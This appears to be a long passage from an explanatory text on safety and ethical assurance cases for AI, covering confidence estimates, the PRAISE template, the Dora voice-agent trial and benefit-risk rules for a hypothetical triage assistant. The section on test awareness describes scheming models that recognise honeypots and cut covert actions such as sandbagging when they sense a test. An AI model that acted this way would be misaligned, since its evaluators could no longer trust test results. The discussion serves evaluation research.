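Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. They worked on its weakest part, the claim about novel attacks, and added the time limit it lacked. In their version, the developer takes the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for withdrawal. The side-claims include one that these steps follow each other without delay.

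This small piece of the argument needs seven estimates of confidence. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three steps, and further doubts about the side-claims, multiplying the confidences gives about 20% for the whole piece, while adding up the doubts leaves a confidence of zero. To reach 95% for the whole piece, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such confidence, particularly in a claim about a future decision. One of the seven estimates depends on whether executives would withdraw a model that earns money.

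Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to produce the estimates, based on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely.

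The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the hacking template would be sustained. Seven had estimates between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get around the further training meant to reveal its abilities, had an estimate of 19%. Repeating the procedure changed the results by only a few percentage points.

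Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility because human experts often disagree widely. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The 19% is especially hard to rely on, since it is a language model's estimate of how likely language models are to deceive their testers.

The estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be sustained, easy to settle and damaging to the top claim. They found that trying to make the estimates improved the case even when the numbers were hard to defend. However, in interviews they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

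The risk left by some doubts is hard to estimate even roughly. If there is doubt about the hacking template's monitoring for novel attacks, Assurance 2.0 requires the assessor to estimate the remaining risk, including the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the world could withstand such an attack. That argument would need evidence about hospitals, banks and power companies as well as about the model.

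### When a model can tell a test from real use

Every calculation so far assumes that the system behaves in tests as it would in use. This assumption is harder to justify for a language model than for an engine, because the model's input may reveal that it is being tested and the model may then respond differently.

A measure of evidence that goes back to codebreaking in the Second World War shows how much this matters. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing, weighed a piece of evidence E for a claim C by asking how much more likely E would be if C were true than if it were false:

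weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

If a scheming model can usually recognise honeypots, passing a series of them is weak evidence that a model will not cause harm when it has the chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trustworthy model always passes and a scheming model that cannot recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass is then ten times as likely from the trustworthy model, and it raises a reader's confidence that the model is trustworthy from 50% to 91%. If the scheming model instead recognises the test nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 91% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only from 50% to 52%.

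In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment that measured part of this effect. They trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to consider written rules against covert behaviour before acting. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it. The scenarios were built to tempt the model, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

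But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers also found that the more aware models were of being tested, the fewer covert actions they took, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the fall. A developer who cited the 0.4% in a safety case would have to include this possibility as a defeater.

The researchers could study o3's awareness of being tested only because it reasons in fairly readable English. A model might recognise a test without writing that it has, and the check becomes weaker as models' reasoning departs from ordinary language. A safety case for a newer model would need its own measurement of this awareness.

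The triage assistant may behave differently in tests even if it is not scheming. A test consultation that begins "45-year-old man with a two-day history of fever and neck stiffness" looks like an examination question, and the assistant may answer it more carefully than "feel rubbish, neck hurts". The developer can reduce the difference by testing with messages that real patients typed, and compare the results with transcripts from the supervised trial. If the assistant does worse in the trial, the bound of 1% no longer describes its performance with patients.

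### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

A developer can follow all these procedures and still want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Critics often point to the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which missed the danger that destroyed one of the planes in 2006.

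Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier models. He thinks writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because it puts them in the role of advocates for the model. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence about risk. That evidence would also be useful to outsiders when it suggests the model is dangerous, whereas a failed safety case may never be published.

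Barrett and colleagues accept the psychological premise behind the charge. They distinguish reasoning towards an accurate answer from reasoning towards a particular one, and they expect developers who write their own safety cases to drift towards the second kind, for instance when choosing test tasks.

One proposal is to set advocates against each other, as a court does with prosecution and defence. The team that wrote the argument would challenge it first, followed by colleagues who did not write it and then outsiders. An outside review of a missile defence system, for example, found a risk of inadvertent launch, and one person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. But outside challengers are in a much weaker position than a prosecutor if they see only what the developer shows them and the developer can overrule their objections.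 A prosecutor can obtain documents, and a judge decides the case.

Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt differently. They say that a safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development, as Greenblatt asks. His criticism then applies to "paper safety", cases written at the end to approve a decision already taken. This is a good answer about when to write a safety case, but a team that starts early can be just as attached to its model as one that starts late.

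Assurance 2.0 changes what the team has to write. An author can even start with the claim that the system is unsafe, list the reasons why it might be, and try to refute each one. This form, called eliminative argumentation, makes the author look for reasons the system may be unsafe, as Leveson and Greenblatt want, but it still covers only the reasons that somebody thought to list.

The record of doubts can also make the developer's case look stronger than it is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters (doubts about the argument) resolved out of the number raised, so seven out of nine is written 7|9. A team that raises two easy doubts and resolves both scores 2|2, and can look better than a team that raises 20 and resolves 19.

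A reader can therefore learn more from the content of the doubts than from their number. If the triage team's file records doubts about the fluent English, the missing diagnoses and the examination-style wording, with the test that settled each one, the team has been looking for ways its assistant could fail. The team that wrote the case may still decide when a doubt is settled or small enough to accept, unless the rules give that decision to somebody else.

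## How an ethical assurance case is built

A developer can show that a system is safe without addressing the concerns of everyone it affects. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical robo-taxi service whose driverless cars take passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. A safety case for the service would have to deal with collisions, but it would not have to show that anybody benefits, or cover the taxi drivers who lose customers and the pedestrians whom the cars' cameras record. The pedestrians did not choose the service, and many of them will never use it.

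Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, give the example of a power station that runs safely and reliably while it pollutes its surroundings. They accept that an engineer could stretch the word "safety" to include pollution, but think that in practice its meaning depends on each industry's priorities, such as compliance with technical standards. Porter and colleagues treat safety as one part of ethics, because avoiding harm is one ethical concern among several. An ethical assurance case therefore includes a safety argument along with arguments about other ethical concerns.

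### What "ethically acceptable" means

Porter and colleagues at the University of York call their template PRAISE, for "principles-based ethics assurance". They drew it in GSN, and a developer, operator or regulator fills it in for a particular system. The top claim is that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose in its intended context. They made the claim about use, which also covers design, because nobody can acceptably use a system that was developed unethically, and people can still misuse a well-designed one.

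The author has to describe the system, its purpose and its context. For the robo-taxi, this means the routes, the traffic, the people who live nearby and the limits of the area. PRAISE therefore suits a product built on a general-purpose language model better than the model itself.

PRAISE defines the use of a system as ethically acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from social contract philosophy, especially the work of T. M. Scanlon. The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost any decision. Reasonable objectors want an arrangement that others with the same attitude could also accept, not simply an advantage for themselves. A taxi company would be unreasonable to reject every scheme that might lose it a customer, but drivers could reasonably reject a scheme that took their work and gave them nothing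 in return.

Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. Porter and colleagues chose them partly because people who are not philosophers already use them in medicine. The four also overlap with much of the content of the well over 80 sets of AI principles that public bodies and companies published between 2014 and 2019.

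The principles are controversial even in medicine. Some ethicists hold that every hard case is unique, that people should judge it by comparing it with clearer cases, and that a list of principles can dull their sense of what the case demands. Munn calls AI principles meaningless because they leave key terms undefined, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

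Porter and colleagues reply that people can compare cases and use principles together, that PRAISE defines its terms and has a place for trade-offs, and that regulation will make ethics harder to ignore. They claim only that the principles are a credible basis, and accept that other approaches could work. A separate part of the template argues for the principles, so a reader who rejects them can see which step to dispute. Their reply to the charge that the principles are meaningless is the least convincing, because PRAISE forbids "unjustified" harm and "undue" constraints on autonomy without specifying what makes a constraint undue.

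### Benefits, harms and autonomy

PRAISE has five main modules. In each of the first three, the case's author lists the affected groups, works through them one by one, and ends with a claim and a table of the groups. The author then uses the three tables in the justice module.

| Module | Goal | Groups that go in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Using the system benefits the groups identified | Everyone who may gain | A claim that the benefits are real and will last, with a table of benefits |
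| Non-maleficence | Using it causes no unjustified harm | Everyone who may bear a risk | A claim that the hazards are under control, with a table of residual risks |
| Human autonomy | Using it does not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy | The people closest to the system | A claim that undue constraints have been dealt with, with a table of constraints |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and constraints are fairly distributed | All groups, with the three tables | Direct support for the top claim |
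| Transparency | The right information is available in the right form | Anyone who has to check the argument | Confidence in the claims of the other modules |

Porter and colleagues name six groups in the beneficence module of the robo-taxi case: passengers, other people in the area, workers who help to build or run the cars, the developer, the operator and the city council. Passengers may travel more easily and cheaply, and pedestrians and residents may have fewer accidents and cleaner air. Whoever writes the case classifies each benefit, estimates how likely it is, judges how much it matters to the group, and arranges to monitor it while the service runs. Passengers could say in a consultation how much they value a shorter journey, but Porter and colleagues admit that measuring the importance of a benefit is an open problem.

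The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A developer who promises that driverless cars will make the air cleaner, for example, needs evidence about passengers as well as exhaust fumes, because the cars could make the air worse if most passengers used to take the bus.

The non-maleficence module works the same way, with severity in place of importance. It covers the physical hazards of a safety case as well as anxiety, loss of privacy, economic exclusion, exploitation in the supply chain and environmental damage. It also covers discrimination, such as when a car recognises some pedestrians less well than others because its developer trained it on unrepresentative data. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination is usually a question of justice, but find it more practical to deal with it alongside other hazards.

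Some risks are justified. People may drive to the shops if they drive carefully, and surgeons may perform risky operations in an emergency. Whoever writes the case has to explain why each remaining risk is tolerable, and there is little guidance for many kinds of harm. HSE has figures for a tolerable risk of death, but Porter and colleagues leave open whether there should be limits for anxiety or lost privacy, and what those limits would be.

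The autonomy module considers a smaller group, the people whose control over their own lives the system directly affects. For the robo-taxi, these are passengers, other road users, residents and some workers. Five conditions apply to each of them:

- The system does not push them into choices they would not otherwise make.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to the things they would want it to respond to.
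- They can give informed consent or opt out.
- They can physically stop it or take control when necessary.

A woman alone in a robo-taxi at night might not want it to stop for a drunk stag party, and a car that ignored her preference would fail the third condition. The stag party might want it to stop, and Porter and colleagues leave such conflicts for later work. The fifth condition requires people to have enough time and skill to intervene, and controls within reach. If a person could not safely take over, the car has to stop by itself.

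Consent is the hardest condition to meet for people who never chose the system, such as pedestrians, who cannot avoid the street. Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators may consent on people's behalf where asking everyone is impractical. The regulator would then have to know what pedestrians would object to, which is a much larger task than checking test results.

### Justice: who gains and who pays

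In the justice module, the author puts the three tables together to see how the system treats each group overall. Using examples from Porter and colleagues, part of the result for the robo-taxi might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little say over fellow passengers |
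| Pedestrians and residents | Fewer accidents, cleaner air | Collisions, cameras, cars that recognise some people less well | No practical way to opt out |
| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | No practical way to opt out |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not considered |

The first step is to look for unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues took from Hansson's ethical risk analysis and adapted into three rules. No group may bear only risk. Any group that bears a risk and gains very little must be compensated. Nobody who bears a risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained.

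The taxi drivers' row breaks the first rule, and the developer or the city would have to compensate them, for instance with retraining or other jobs. Pedestrians may come under the second rule if the cars make the streets only slightly safer. If changing the cars, the service or the streets cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues would not allow the service to start. The passengers' gains cannot make up for a row that has only risks, although a calculation of total benefit might favour the service because passengers far outnumber drivers.

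The way an assurance case groups people can decide whether a rule applies. In the non-maleficence module, Porter and colleagues put taxi drivers in the same group as pedestrians and residents. The group as a whole gains from safer streets and cleaner air, so it passes the first rule even though the drivers lose out. Porter and colleagues consider the drivers separately when they apply the rule, but a developer in a hurry might not. A regulator could therefore ask whether any group in the table contains people who would fare very differently.

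The second step is to make sure that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The robo-taxi may be convenient for most passengers but useless to a disabled person who cannot get into it. It may also mean that low-income residents have to go further to find affordable transport. These people could gain something from the service and still end up further behind their neighbours.

For the third step, Porter and colleagues adapt reflective equilibrium, a method they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. A team from several disciplines meets with the affected groups, or with representatives they trust. Together they move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, adjusting the arrangement to fit. For example, residents might dislike having cameras in their street. The principle of autonomy supports their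 objection, but the engineers point out that the cars cannot drive without cameras. The group might then agree that the operator must delete the recordings after a day. The process ends when everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise.

Porter and colleagues list conditions on which such a group might agree to the robo-taxi service:

- The council publishes figures on air quality and reconsiders the service if the air falls below an agreed standard.
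- The streets are adapted for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- The organisers consult residents again, to check that the service does not unduly influence their daily habits.
- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Taxi drivers receive adequate compensation.

### Whose agreement counts

A meeting of this kind could easily become a negotiation that the richest participant wins. Rawls suggested that people should imagine themselves behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own place in society and so have a reason to care about everyone's. Porter and colleagues doubt that a participant such as a taxi operator can set aside its own position in this way. They prefer Scanlon's approach, in which participants keep their interests but share the aim of reaching a conclusion they can justify to everyone. They also want the most vulnerable groups to be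 well represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on that shared aim.

This reduces the risk that a developer picks stakeholders who will agree with it, but somebody still has to choose the representatives and the ethicist. Porter and colleagues also ask how far the list of affected people should extend. It could include the miners who dig up the raw materials, the workers who label images for training, and people not yet born. Leaving out these groups keeps the case manageable, but it can also make the table look more favourable, and Porter and colleagues warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

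It is also doubtful whether ethics fits a structure of goals and evidence. A measurement of air quality can support a claim about air quality, but the claim that the distribution is fair rests mainly on a panel's agreement. The top claim concerns what anyone affected could reasonably reject, and a panel may accept something that others could reasonably reject, or block something out of stubbornness. Porter and colleagues say that the template should support human judgement and should not be automated or treated as a checklist. On that reading, the upper part of an ethical assurance case records a judgement and the reasons for it, so readers can dispute those reasons more easily than if the developer had only announced its decision.

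Readers need information to dispute them, and the transparency module is supposed to provide it. Porter and colleagues distinguish information about the system from information about the decisions people made while building it. If the cars regularly failed to hand over control in one part of the city, investigators would need to know what the training data contained and why the developer chose it.

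They give transparency only a supporting role because it can also do harm. A developer can hide an awkward fact in a mass of documents, and some details would help an attacker. They take their standard for good information from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, which require it to be true, relevant, clear and neither too much nor too little. They leave open how to establish the right amount.

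### The trial on Dora

Dora was the first real AI system on which PRAISE was tried. It is an automated voice agent, developed by Ufonia, that phones patients for routine conversations, such as a check after a cataract operation. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora by the time *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results.

Dora used a language model at the time, but probably not to compose its replies freely. Commercial software transcribed the patient's speech, and Ufonia's software, built on a pre-trained language model, interpreted it. Another model, trained on complete conversations, guided the call through what Kaas and colleagues call "secure modular dialogue". The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well PRAISE would work for a chatbot that can say almost anything.

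Six people, three from York and three from Ufonia, did the assessment and wrote the study, and two others contributed early on. They held four workshops to discuss the template's modules in turn. Before turning to justice, they went back over their earlier claims to write down the assumptions behind them and look for evidence. One assumption was that patients are healthier because Dora is consistent.

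Some of the evidence was already quite good. In one study, an eye specialist assessed the same cataract patients as Dora without knowing its recommendations. Dora's sensitivity, the share of patients needing attention that it identified, was 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%), so it could plausibly have missed as many as 15% of them. In a review of 1,015 calls made in ordinary use, 742 patients answered and completed the call. Of these, 445 then needed no appointment with a clinician, which is 60% of completed calls and 44% of all calls.

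The workshops also considered the hospitals and Ufonia, which stood to gain money and reputation and faced legal and financial risks. The more interesting findings concerned patients and frontline clinicians:

| Principle | Patients | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Convenient and consistent follow-up, no travel | Less repetitive work and more time for skilled work, if the hospital arranges it |
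| Non-maleficence | Missed symptoms, bias, misuse of data | Less practice for trainees, mostly difficult cases, unclear legal liability |
| Autonomy | May change how they speak; consent by staying on the line | Cannot refuse the system; can do little once the calls have started |
| Justice | Possibly worse care for people with limited English or complex needs | May take the blame for a system they did not choose |

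Patients who could not use Dora might still benefit from it. After one hospital service introduced it for cataract patients, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four, because the calls freed clinicians' time. It is still unclear whether this is fair to patients who cannot use Dora, since those who can get the convenience of a call as well as the shorter wait.

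Kaas and colleagues found that they had thought much more carefully about risks to patients than about risks to clinicians. They had assumed that clinicians would benefit from having fewer routine calls. But a doctor who sees only difficult cases may burn out sooner, and research on whether health software reduces burnout has had mixed results. Clinicians also risked becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. Giving them more control would lose some of the benefit, because Dora can call 80 patients at once and no clinician can listen in on that many calls.

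Dora passed the test for unacceptable combinations of roles only on the assumption that its constraints on autonomy were not undue, which Kaas and colleagues could not determine. Clinicians cannot consent individually to Dora, but in a public health service they already follow many procedures that they did not choose. Dora is therefore not unusual in this respect, but that does not show that the existing practice is acceptable, so the result for justice remains provisional.

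In the reflective-equilibrium discussion, the group suggested offering patients the choice of a call from a person, or a number to ring if they were worried. Hospitals could make clear who is responsible when Dora makes a mistake, and explain the system better. Hospitals and Ufonia could reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure, and press for clearer law on clinicians' liability. Most of these measures would require hospitals to act, alone or with Ufonia.

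The choice of participants limits what the trial can prove. Half of the authors worked for the company that sold Dora, and no outside group of patients or frontline clinicians took part. The group still found a serious problem for clinicians, which counts in favour of the method. But the result depended on whether clinicians' loss of control was undue, and people who work at a clinic might have had a view on that.

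Kaas and colleagues planned to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators, and already had ethics approval to record participants' views. They had left out environmental damage to keep the study manageable. They also had no way to compare a patient's convenience with a clinician's loss of control, because the two have no common unit. PRAISE does not supply one and leaves the comparison to the people taking part.

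### The Turing Institute's method

Burr and Leslie developed a separate method at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Porter and colleagues fixed the structure of the argument first and want affected people to help fill it in. Burr and Leslie would rather let the structure emerge from existing cases or from discussions with affected people. For example, if several teams made similar arguments that their systems respected human dignity, later teams could start from that shared argument.

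Burr and Leslie's method has three stages, called reflect, act and justify. Their example is an invented hospital tool that predicts which incoming patients are likely to get worse. The team first reflects on its goals. The claim "the tool is fair" is too vague, so the team instead claims that the tool can help advance health equity when healthcare professionals use it in a formal healthcare setting, and defines health equity. The team also considers how this goal relates to others. The claim about fairness may depend on one about explainability, because patients cannot give informed consent to a recommendation that nobody can explain to them.

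In the second stage, the team goes through the project from planning to withdrawal and decides what it must do in each phase. Hospital records may contain little data on people who live far from a clinic or cannot afford time off work, so the team asks independent experts to check the data for this bias before it trains the model. In the third stage, the team attaches evidence, such as the experts' findings, to its claims. Burr and Leslie expect teams to repeat the three stages throughout the project so that they find gaps early.

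The case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the team reports that it adjusted the model until its predictions were uncorrelated with patients' ethnicity. A reader can accept the report and still think that this is the wrong kind of fairness for a hospital. Burr and Leslie's team would justify its choice by saying that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after discussion. As in PRAISE, the argument ultimately rests on a group's agreement, so a reader needs to know who was in the group.

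In 2022 researchers at the institute applied the method to mental health apps and similar technology. *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) describes their workshops with students, university administrators, regulators, developers, researchers and users. The McPin Foundation helped run the discussions with people who had experience of using the technology.

The groups had different concerns. Developers wanted clearer guidance and found regulation burdensome, while policy-makers said the line between a medical device and a "well-being" app was unclear. Users worried about poor consent procedures, weak privacy policies, the loss of in-person care, and unequal access. In the foreword, Cath Biddle of the charity Mind cites its 2021 survey of almost 2,000 people about NHS mental health services delivered by phone or online, in which 69% appreciated not having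 to travel but 23% said the support had made their mental health worse. An author who wrote only "convenient for most patients" in the table of benefits would miss that second group, and would not learn whether it was mostly made up of particular kinds of patient.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* summarises two argument templates that came out of the workshops. The fairness template covers bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The explainability template covers transparency and accountability, responsible governance of the project, informed and autonomous decisions, and sustainable impact. The institute acknowledges that an assurance case needs discussion and expertise from across a project team, which may take a lot of time and be difficult in large or scattered teams. Burr and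 Powell recommend research into how organisations could reduce the time burden on developers.

The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes free software that the two institutions built. The software guides users through an assurance case step by step, offers templates, and lets people publish their cases and comment on those of others. York and Turing researchers also wrote *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* together (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024), with Porter, Habli and Kaas among the coauthors. In an August 2025 talk, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI*, Burr said that two publicly funded projects, in healthcare and aviation, were using the method.

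Burr and Leslie address the suspicion that companies will use ethical assurance to make a bad project look respectable. They answer that a written argument is open to criticism, so its gaps are more likely to come to light, and that the team has to connect its actions to its reasons at every stage. This protects against misuse only if critics can read the case and somebody has to respond to them. Otherwise, a company could keep the argument to itself, or publish it and ignore the comments.

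Burr and Leslie also worry about too much documentation. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they think trust depends on people being able to check one another's claims. If developers generate documents automatically, users are left to check them without the time or expertise to do so. Burr and Leslie therefore use fewer symbols in their diagrams than GSN does, which makes the diagrams less precise but easier for outsiders to discuss.

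Burr and Leslie respond to the complaint that the method is too demanding by saying that "no one said ethics was easy", but they take the problem seriously for small firms and public bodies. They suggest that a low-risk project could use the method to guide discussion and keep a short record. The developer would usually judge the risk at the start, before consulting anyone affected. In the mental health workshops, developers were mainly concerned about guidance and regulation, while users raised the loss of in-person care.

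## Weighing benefits against risks before release

A list of the people an AI system would help and the people it might harm does not settle whether to release it. Somebody also needs a rule for turning the list into a decision. Four such rules can give different answers about the same system:

- Fixed ceiling: refuse any system whose risk is above a set level, whatever its benefits.
- Net expected benefit: add up the expected benefits, subtract the expected harms, and release the system if the result is positive.
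- Net benefit within limits: do the same sum, but refuse any system that harms a particular group too much.
- Case-by-case judgement: weigh the evidence without a formula and state the reasons.

HSE derives the fixed ceiling from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A company cannot exceed the ceiling by promising larger benefits. But regulators who rely on a ceiling alone often base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which can alarm the public and cost far more than the protection is worth.

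Weighing expected benefits against expected harms avoids that problem but sets no upper bound on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify anything. HSE therefore combines the two approaches. It rules out risks above its ceiling unless there are exceptional reasons, and accepts that people may tolerate lower risks in return for jobs, cheaper goods or convenience. Electricity, for example, carries an annual risk of death of about one in a million, but it saves many more lives by powering lights, heating, lifts and life support machines.

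### Three rules applied to the triage assistant

Suppose the health service ran the hypothetical triage assistant alongside the telephone line it would replace, and doctors later established which patients had been seriously ill. The table shows the invented results, scaled up to 50,000 seriously ill patients a year. "Helped" patients are those the phone line would have missed but the assistant gets to care in time. "Harmed" patients are those the phone line would have caught but the assistant wrongly reassures.

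| Seriously ill patients | Number | Missed by phone line | Missed by assistant | Helped | Harmed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 45,000 | 950 | 100 | 900 | 50 | 850 |
| Limited English | 5,000 | 100 | 350 | 0 | 250 | −250 |
| All | 50,000 | 1,050 | 450 | 900 | 300 | 600 |

Suppose a health service plans to replace a phone line with an AI assistant, on the condition that the assistant misses no more than 1% of seriously ill patients. The assistant misses 0.9% and passes. The phone line misses 2.1%, so it would fail the same test. If the assistant missed 1.2%, or 600 patients a year, the limit would rule it out, and patients would have to keep using the phone line, which misses 450 more.

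The assistant also passes the test of net expected benefit, because it helps 900 patients and harms 300, a net gain of 600. This calculation gives equal weight to each patient helped and each patient harmed. Many people would give more weight to the 300, who would have been safe if nobody had replaced the phone line. If the health service counts each harmed patient twice, the net gain falls to 300, and if it counts each one three times, there is no gain.

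These two results depend only on the totals. Patients with limited English get none of the gain but 250 of the 300 errors, and their chance of false reassurance when seriously ill rises from 2% to 7%. A regulator who applies net benefit within limits would have to reject the assistant as it stands. It fails if the regulator applies the 1% ceiling to each group separately, and it breaks the rule in PRAISE's justice module that no group may bear only risk. HSE warns that a hazard with a low average risk can fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or particularly susceptible people.

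### Turning the result into a condition of release

The health service could send patients with limited English to human interpreters, who ask about their symptoms and type the answers into the assistant in fluent English. If 90 patients in this group are then helped and 20 harmed, the group's net loss of 250 becomes a gain of 70, and the total rises from 600 to 920. Here the fairer arrangement also does more good overall, but it will not always do so. If the interpreters slowed the service so much that the total came to only 500, the original assistant would have the higher net expected benefit, but the limits would still rule it out.

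A regulator can make the interpreters a condition of release, but the app then has to recognise who needs one. With interpreters, the assistant wrongly reassures 30 of the group's 5,000 seriously ill patients, or 0.6%. If the app fails to recognise one in ten of these patients, 500 type for themselves, and the assistant wrongly reassures 7% of them, or 35 people. It also wrongly reassures 27 of the other 4,500. That makes 62 in 5,000, or 1.2%, which is above the 1% ceiling. To stay within the ceiling, the app has to recognise at least 94 in every 100.

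The regulator can write that figure into the condition, and the developer has to add to the safety case a sub-claim that the app achieves it. The context of the safety case also changes, from adults who type in English to adults who type in fluent English or use an interpreter.

A smaller problem is the new gap between the two groups. With interpreters, the assistant misses 0.6% of patients with limited English and 0.2% of fluent patients. Both groups are safer than with the phone line, which missed about 2% of each. But Porter and colleagues want developers to check that a system does not entrench existing inequalities, and people with limited English may already get worse care elsewhere. The regulator could therefore also require the health service to publish the results for both groups and work on closing the gap.

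### Judgement with stated reasons

Medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks without a fixed formula. The US Food and Drug Administration explains its approach in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Because all drugs can have harmful effects, the agency judges a drug safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks. It considers how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, how good the evidence is and what could be done about the remaining risks. It may accept a serious risk in a drug for patients whom no other treatment helps, but is likely to be stricter about a preventive medicine for healthy people.

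The agency can approve a drug only for patients in whom the benefits outweigh the risks, such as those of a certain age or with a severe form of the disease. It can also require warnings on the label or further studies after approval. Sometimes it refuses a drug that individual patients would accept, because it has to judge the effect on the intended patients as a whole. For drugs that people may misuse, it also counts the harm to others who obtain them, which is a useful precedent for language models.

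A regulator who treated the triage assistant like a drug might approve it only for fluent patients. The total gain would be 850, and the assistant would harm no patients with limited English, but the health service would have to keep the phone line open for them. When the FDA restricts a drug, other patients keep the treatments they already have, whereas a health service may buy an assistant so that it can close the phone line.

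When a regulator has no formula for weighing benefits against risks, outsiders can only check its reasons. American law requires the FDA to use a structured framework, partly to make its decisions more consistent and easier to explain. Citeline's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved* describes a consultant's study which found that the framework explains approval decisions well but that people have trouble finding the summaries. Decisions based on judgement also depend on what reviewers think to ask. Reviewers would discover the 250 errors among patients with limited English only if they asked for results by group. A written limit for each group would require the developer to produce those results.

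### The BIG argument

A regulator who uses any of these rules needs to be able to compare the evidence on safety, fairness and privacy. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for combining that evidence. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument deals with safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, so that a developer does not achieve safety by unjustifiably reducing fairness or people's control over their lives. An integrated argument shows how the technical, social and ethical claims depend on one another. A grounded argument follows established safety engineering, in which engineers judge safety in a stated context and put more effort into larger risks.

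The structure has an ethics argument at the top, for which Habli and colleagues use PRAISE. Below it are safety arguments about whole systems, including the people who work with them and the backup measures. An aviation case might need separate arguments for ground and airborne equipment. Each system argument rests on an argument about the AI model inside the system, whose form depends on whether the model is general-purpose or has a specific purpose. If a developer adapts a general-purpose model for a narrow task, the case can link the two kinds of model argument.

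Safety is part of every module of the ethics argument. For example, if a hospital relies on a nurse to catch a system's mistakes, the nurse must be free to overrule the system, so a claim about the nurse's autonomy also supports the claim about safety.

The clearest example among narrow systems is a model that learns to recommend sepsis treatment. A sudden change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and altered the data the model received, and the figure fell to 8%. That is still almost three times the clinicians' figure, and the example includes no evidence on whether patients would do better overall, so a regulator would know the remaining risk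 but not the benefit to weigh it against.

In another example, a satellite system detects wildfires. A missed fire delays help, and a false alarm may leave crews unavailable for a real fire. The system must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements combine a fixed limit on missed fires with a comparison for false alarms. The triage assistant needs a similar pair of requirements, because its developer could reduce the number of missed patients by having it send more healthy people to the doctor.

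A robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home raises more ethical concerns. It has to monitor a user who is partly undressed, and it can contact a support team. Habli and colleagues list privacy, dignity and the user's right to withdraw consent among the concerns. They describe a method for turning these concerns into rules that engineers can check for conflicts, but they do not work through any such conflict to a decision.

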